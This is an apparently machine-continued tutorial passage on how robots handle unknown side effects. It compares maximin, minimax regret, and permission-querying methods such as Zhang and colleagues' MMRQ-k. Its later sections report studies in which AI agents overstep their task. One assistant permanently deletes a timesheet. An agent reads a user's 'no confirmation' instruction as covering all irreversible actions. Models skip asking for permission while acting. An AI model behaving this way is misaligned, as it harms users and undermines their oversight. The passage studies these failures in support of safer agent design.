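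Multiplying every value under the floor hypothesis by 3 leaves the owner's preferences and choices unchanged. But it makes the worst case for route A −6 and its largest regret 21, so the robot takes route B under both rules. Watching a perfectly rational owner would not reveal which units are right, because the same plans are best either way. The shortcut example avoids this problem only because the gain of 10 has the same value under every hypothesis, which gives the designer a common unit for the penalties.

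Puppe and Schlag show how much the usual justifications rely on such comparisons. They consider plans whose values under a bad hypothesis are always lower than any possible value under a good one. Maximin then depends only on the values under the bad hypothesis. Yet a rule that uses only the good hypothesis also satisfies Milnor's conditions, because the requirement that labels don't matter rules nothing out when no value can occur under both. They find that the axioms for minimax regret also fail to single it out unless the ranges of possible values overlap, even though it uses only differences within each hypothesis.

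Even with common units, the hypotheses with the largest stakes tend to dominate. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a planner can adjust n quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the choice under either rule, given certain conditions on the costs. Under those conditions, if a robot can adjust only its speed, at most two scenarios determine its choice, even if the designer has listed fifty. Anderson and Zachary think planners who use these rules have often replaced arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

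### Rescaling the stakes

One remedy is to rescale the values so that the best plan is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0 under every hypothesis. A plan's regret is then a fraction of the gap between the best and worst plans. If crossing and staying are the only plans available, both have a largest relative regret of 1, since each is the worst plan for some w. They therefore tie under this rule, whether the penalty limit is 15 or a million.

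Adding the detour helps because, with a limit of 15, its largest relative regret is 0.6. This occurs when the surface is harmless and the detour gives up 6 of a possible 10. Crossing and staying still have largest relative regrets of 1, so the robot takes the detour. But rescaling also makes the result depend on bad options. If the robot has no detour but could drive into a wall, for −100 whatever w is, the largest relative regret becomes 0.05 for crossing and about 0.09 for staying, so adding the wall option makes the robot cross.

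Another remedy is to divide each plan's value by the best plan's value and choose the plan whose lowest ratio is highest. Computer scientists use a version of this, the competitive ratio, for algorithms that must act before they have seen all their input. But this method works only if the value scale has a meaningful zero. Adding 20 to every value in the shortcut example makes the lowest ratio 0.75 for crossing and 0.67 for staying, so the robot crosses. Adding 6 instead makes the lowest ratios 0.17 and 0.375, so the robot stays.

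Liu and colleagues' common scale doesn't help with novel features, because it depends only on how rewards vary under their reference policy.

Halpern and Leung instead multiply the regret under each hypothesis by a weight between 0 and 1, reflecting how seriously the robot takes that hypothesis. Evidence changes the weights in proportion to how probable it was under each hypothesis. If the delivery robot learns that the first 100 cupcakes are intact, the weight on ten broken cupcakes falls from 1 to about 0.39. The largest weighted regret from continuing falls from 10,000 to about 3,900, below the 4,999 from checking, so the robot continues. As evidence accumulates, the rule approaches maximizing expected value.

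For a novel feature, the training data fit every penalty equally well, so they don't change the weights the designer chose. Suppose the designer gives full weight to penalties up to k and a weight of k/w to any larger penalty w. The weighted regret from crossing is always below k, however large the penalties get, while the regret from staying is 10. If k is 5, the robot crosses even if the penalty has no upper limit, but if k is 20, it stays as soon as the limit exceeds 20.

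## Asking the user before causing an unknown effect

If the robot can ask someone whether an effect is acceptable, it can use one rule to decide what to do and a different one to decide what to ask.

Maximin is poorly suited to choosing questions because, under maximin, a question's value depends only on its worst answer. That answer is always "no", which leaves the robot with the plan it already had. A perfect sensor had no value to the maximin robot at the shortcut for the same reason. Minimax regret can distinguish useful questions from useless ones, because a robot that asks a useless question may miss a much better plan.

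In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), the robot treats every effect that nobody has approved as forbidden and uses minimax regret only to choose its questions for the user.

### Free, locked and unknown features

Zhang and colleagues sort features into three groups. The robot knows it may change free features, such as its own position, and must not change locked ones, such as a priceless vase, while the rest are unknown to it. For the user, every feature is either free or locked, and they assume the robot is never wrong about the features it has already put in one of those two groups.

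Until the user answers, the robot treats unknown features as locked. It looks for the plan with the highest task reward among those that never reach a state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. In a linear program over visit frequencies, this only requires setting the frequency of every such state to 0.

The result is the same as maximin with unlimited penalties if some plan avoids all unknown effects. If every plan changes an unknown feature, as in the leaking pipe example, maximin can still pick a plan, but the linear program has no solution.

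Locking the unknown features removes the penalty weight w from the calculation. A feature becomes free only if the user says yes to changing it, and the permitted plans differ only in task reward, so nobody has to say how large w could be. The drawback is that a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how much benefit would justify a side effect. For example, a user can't say that they would accept a dirty carpet to save an hour but not to save a minute.

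### Finding the features worth asking about

In Zhang and colleagues' main example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet and leaves it dirty. The robot could instead go through door 1, which is already open, move box 1 or box 2 out of the way, and open door 2. It could also walk around the boxes and open door 2. The boxes may contain something fragile, and the user may want door 2 kept shut.

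Suppose the routes have the following values, and a long way round changes nothing that the robot is unsure about:

| Route | Unknown features it changes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet | 10 |
| Past box 1 | Box 1, door 2 | 8 |
| Past box 2 | Box 2, door 2 | 7 |
| Around the boxes | Door 2 | 5 |
| Long way round | None | 2 |

A feature is worth asking about only if the best permitted plan would change it under some combination of answers. To find these features, the planner starts with no unknown feature locked, and the best plan crosses the carpet. It then locks the carpet, and the best plan moves box 1 and opens door 2. If it also locks box 1, the best plan moves box 2, and if it locks both boxes, the best plan goes around them. If the carpet and door 2 are locked, the robot can only take the long way round. None of these plans involves box 3 or door 3, so the robot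 has no reason to ask about them.

There are 16 ways to lock some, all or none of the four relevant features, but the planner has to solve only five of these cases. For example, the best plan with the carpet locked doesn't touch box 2, so it is still the best plan if box 2 is locked too. In the worst case, each additional relevant feature doubles the number of planning problems, but irrelevant features don't have this effect.

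### Choosing questions by regret

Suppose the user will tolerate one interruption, in which the robot may ask about k features. Let q be the features it asks about and c the features that the user would in fact allow it to change. After the answer, the robot may change only the features that are in both. Write u(q, c) for the value of its best plan at that point. Then

largest regret of q = maximum over q′ and c of [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)]

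where q′ is any other question about k features. The robot asks the question whose largest regret is smallest. With k = 2, the example gives:

| Features in the question | Regret if only the carpet is allowed | If only box 1 and door 2 are | If only box 2 and door 2 are | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet, door 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Carpet, box 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Carpet, box 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
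| Box 1, door 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Box 2, door 2 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Box 1, box 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 8 |

The robot asks about the carpet and door 2. In the worst case, the user would have allowed it to move box 1 and open door 2 but not to dirty the carpet. The robot then learns only that it may open door 2, so it walks around the boxes and gets 5 instead of 8.

No question here can have a regret above 8, the difference between the fastest route and the long way round, even if a penalty could be infinite. Unlimited penalties led to refusal, recklessness or no answer at all when minimax regret was used to choose the robot's actions. They do no harm here because regret is used only to rank the questions, not to permit effects that the user has not approved. The rule still depends on the menu, but at worst this leads to a poorly chosen question.

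The shortcut example works the same way. If the detour is available, the robot takes it unless the user says crossing is fine. Asking could raise the value from 4 to 10, so it is worth at most 6, whatever the limit on w.

Comparing every possible question becomes slow as k increases, so Zhang and colleagues prove two results that let their algorithm, MMRQ-k, skip many of them:

- Suppose the algorithm has checked every question it can form from some group of features, and none of the worst cases involves a plan that changes a feature outside the group. The best question from the group is then the best overall.
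- Every question has a worst-case rival plan. A new question cannot beat an old one if, among the features that the old question's rival plan would change, it covers none that the old question missed.

These results help more in some layouts than in others. In one of the paper's examples, the algorithm finds the best two-feature question after looking at only three carpets, but in another it has to consider every pair.

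### Tests against exhaustive search and a greedy method

Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm in 1,500 trials on a 6×6 grid with 10 randomly placed carpets. The robot started in one corner and had to reach a switch in the opposite corner. Entering a bare cell reduced its reward by a random amount up to 1, while entering a carpeted cell didn't reduce it, so the robot generally preferred the carpets. It didn't know whether it was allowed to dirty any of them. Two edges of the grid had no carpets, which guaranteed a safe route. The robot could ask one question before it moved.

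MMRQ-k and exhaustive search both found a question that minimized the maximum regret in every case, but MMRQ-k was much faster. The other main method tested was a greedy one adapted from work by Viappiani and Boutilier, which builds a question by repeatedly adding the features that the current worst-case rival plan would change. The greedy method did well when k was small but fell behind as k grew, and the gap was largest when all ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four. As k approached 10, every method did well because the question covered nearly every carpet.

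The greedy method can go wrong. Suppose that crossing carpets A and B is worth 10, crossing A alone is worth 9, crossing C alone is worth 8, and the safe route is worth 0. The greedy method asks about A and B because the best plan needs both. If the user would have allowed only C, the regret is 8. Asking about A and C has a largest regret of 1, because crossing A alone is nearly as good as crossing both A and B. In slides about the paper, Zhang and colleagues give a similar example in which the largest regret is 10 for the greedy question and 1 for the best question.

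The tests covered only small simulated worlds where the robot's movements were perfectly predictable. For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues suggest approximations, such as using one answer for all boxes when the same answer is known to apply to all of them. A poor approximation may lead the robot to ask a less useful question, but it can't make the robot's behavior unsafe, because the plan it carries out still has to avoid everything unapproved.

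### When no useful plan is known to be safe

The 2018 method improves on a safe plan that the robot already has. But in many buildings, every route to the switch changes something the user might object to, so the only plan known to be safe is to stay put, which doesn't complete the task. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) therefore requires a plan to reach the goal as well. The robot asks the user about one feature at a time until it finds such a plan or proves that none exists. In the second case, it tells the user that it can't do the task safely, which is more helpful than standing still without explanation.

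The robot tries to ask as few questions as possible on average, so it needs a probability that each feature is free. For a novel feature this probability may be little more than a guess, but a bad guess only leads to extra questions.

Suppose one route changes features 1 and 2 and another changes features 1 and 3. If the robot finds a locked feature on each route, it knows that no safe plan exists. To prove that a safe plan exists, it must find a free feature in every minimal set of features that would block both routes if locked. Here those sets are {1} and {2, 3}.

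Suppose feature 1 is free with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.6. If the robot asks about feature 1 first, it needs 1.7 questions on average, because a "no" rules out both routes. A more obvious approach is to start with the feature most likely to be free on the route most likely to be safe. The robot then asks about feature 2 or 3 first and needs 2.24 questions on average.

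Zhang and colleagues find such questions with a score that counts progress toward either conclusion:

score = P(free) × (share of blocking sets that contain the feature) + P(locked) × (share of routes that contain it)

Feature 1 scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and the others score 0.5 each. This score doesn't account for the probability that a safe route exists. If feature 1 is free with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1, the robot still asks about feature 1 first and needs 2.71 questions on average. A more elaborate score estimates how many questions will remain after each answer. With this score, the robot asks about feature 2 first, since it will probably end up proving that no safe route exists, and the average falls to 2.09.

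In tests on a 6×6 grid with 10 to 14 carpets and some walls, both scores led to nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. Computing that strategy took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, while computing the scores took far less time. The more elaborate score did slightly better but needed a little more computation. On a 10×10 grid with 40 carpets, it also came closest to the performance of a questioner who already knew the answers.

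### Asking about rewards instead of permission

A system can also ask how much an effect matters to the user. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) extends inverse reward design with a series of questions in which the designer picks the best of several reward functions. In the paper's example, Alice's shopping program learns that she dislikes layovers but not that she dislikes overnight flights, because it never chose an overnight flight in training. The program then offers her two reward functions that both ignore layovers. With the first, it would buy a $6 overnight flight, and with the second, an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, which shows that she will pay more to avoid flying overnight.

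The program chooses the question with the largest expected information gain, which is its uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the true reward. The subtraction matters because an inconsistent person's answers can be hard to predict even when the true reward is known. In simulations with a single training environment, as few as five answers to small random questions gave better results in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design.

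Between answers, the program acts on the average of the remaining possible rewards, so its caution depends on the prior. Mindermann and colleagues also admit that the program can't learn the weight of a feature absent from the training environment, such as lava. Its questions are about behavior in that environment, whereas Zhang and colleagues' robot asks about the new feature itself.

In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), the robot asks about batches of environments that it has encountered in use, and it plans cautiously in the meantime. In one experiment, each new batch introduced new features. The robot still reached the best possible performance after about 40 updates, compared with at most 30 when every feature was present from the start. Each update requires a separate answer, and in the experiment a program that knew the true reward supplied them all.

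Liampas tried two kinds of cautious planning: worst-case planning over 10 or 100 sampled weights, and subtracting the variance of the reward from its average. A small variance penalty worked best. Even so, while the robot was unsure of the reward, it often passed up safe, valuable routes, a familiar drawback of caution that Liampas calls "blindness to success". The protection is also incomplete, because the robot encounters the new environments before the questions about them are asked.

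In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), the robot also chooses the form of its question. It may ask for approval, a correction, a demonstration, a ranking or other feedback, depending on what it expects to learn, how much effort the answer takes and how likely the person is to reply. It groups similar situations and asks more often about those where it has been wrong. In a simulated city, the average cost of reaching the goal was 36 for a robot that ignored side effects, 49 for the robot that asked and 51 for a robot that knew the true penalties. The robot that asked had a higher cost than the one that ignored side effects because it avoided more damage.

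The robot initially assumes that none of its actions has side effects, so it allows them all by default. This is acceptable in a simulator but dangerous in a home. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) instead combines uncertainty-based questions with a pessimistic reward estimate. It favors questions about rewards that are both uncertain and likely to matter to a good plan, much as Regan and Boutilier's method did.

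| Method | How it chooses questions | How it acts in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2018) | Smallest largest regret | Treats unknown effects as forbidden |
| Zhang and colleagues (2020) | Fewest expected questions | Treats unknown effects as forbidden |
| Mindermann and colleagues | Information gain | Uses the average reward |
| Liampas | Information gain | Assumes the worst case or penalizes variance |
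| Anand and Saisubramanian | Information gain, effort and chance of a reply | Assumes actions are safe until told otherwise |

Only the methods that forbid unknown effects need neither a prior nor a limit on the penalty to act safely.

### How far to trust the answers

All five methods were tested with simulated people, who, unlike real users, don't get tired of being asked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that time and fatigue affect how closely they monitor AI agents. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that commercial agents tend to offer automated checks, which users can't always control, as the only alternative to constant requests for permission.

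Asking about every action doesn't guarantee careful answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. The 34 people who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of these actions, and 12 of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

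Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They saw about 11 requests instead of 18, but they approved 67% of the requests that went beyond the task and did not reliably spend less time overall. Some approvals may have been sincere, since a person might welcome travel insurance they hadn't requested. The participants also had nothing real at stake. Even so, a "yes" is weaker evidence than Zhang and colleagues assume.

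Their guarantee requires every answer to be correct. A mistaken "no" loses only the plan's benefit, but a mistaken "yes" can lead to any amount of damage. If one "yes" in 100 is wrong, crossing the surface for a gain of 10 is worthwhile on average only if the penalty when the "yes" is wrong averages less than 1,000. A strict maximin robot that allowed for mistaken answers, and had no limit on w, would never cross, whatever the user said. Asking therefore works only if the designer is willing to treat a "yes" as certain to be correct. That is reasonable for a carpet but less so for something irreplaceable, in which case the robot could ask for confirmation or a second person's approval.

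An agent can also read too much into an answer. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user tells an agent to delete a file without asking for confirmation. The agent then saves a note that the user never wants to be asked, "even for irreversible actions". Under Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the user's answer would let the robot change only the feature it had asked about.

A "yes" doesn't answer some questions, such as those about timing. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, replied "Yes, go ahead with that action" whenever a language model stopped to ask something. The model went on to act after 97.5% of simple requests for permission, but after only a third of questions about timing.

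Agents may also fail to ask. All ten models that Pochampally tested asked less often when they had to carry out a task than when they judged a proposed action, and one fell from 47.5% of cases to 4.2%. But when a written rule determined whether to ask, the three models tested this way decided correctly at least 97% of the time. A designer who wants an agent to treat unapproved effects as forbidden should therefore state the rule explicitly.

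The number of questions the robot will need is hard to predict. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that the usual minimax regret method shows how good the current choice is but sets no advance limit on the number of questions needed to reach a given regret. A low regret for one set of options also doesn't generally carry over to another, so a robot that has asked enough questions for one building may have to ask more in the next.

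### Effects that the robot cannot ask about

A robot can't ask about a feature that it doesn't represent. In both of their papers, Zhang and colleagues give the robot a complete list of features, and in the 2020 paper they assume that the user understands them. A robot may detect something new only as an unusual pattern in its sensor readings and be unable to describe it. Sending the user a photograph or asking them to come and look might help, but the user would still have to guess which effects matter.

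Other effects happen too quickly to ask about first. A self-driving car that detects a strange object in its lane can't wait for a reply. Zhang and colleagues' robot asks before it moves, which works for effects it can foresee from its plan. For the rest, it needs a fallback that someone approved in advance, such as slowing down, which may also give it time to ask.

### What to do when no answer comes

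If the user doesn't reply, the feature should stay locked, and the robot then takes the best plan that causes no unapproved effect. At the shortcut, this gives up at most 6 if the detour is available and 10 if it isn't, whereas crossing without permission could do unlimited damage. The user can also end the delay at any time by answering, but some damage is permanent.

An agent shouldn't fall back on minimax regret just because the user doesn't answer, since silence sets no bounds on w. If the designer assumed a wide range for w centered on 0, the agent would treat an unanswered question as permission.

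The exception is when waiting is harmful, as it may be for the robot carrying medicine. Before the robot is in use, someone should decide which effects it may cause in an emergency, or how bad they could be. If that person can set a low enough limit on w, the robot can go ahead under maximin without waiting for a reply.
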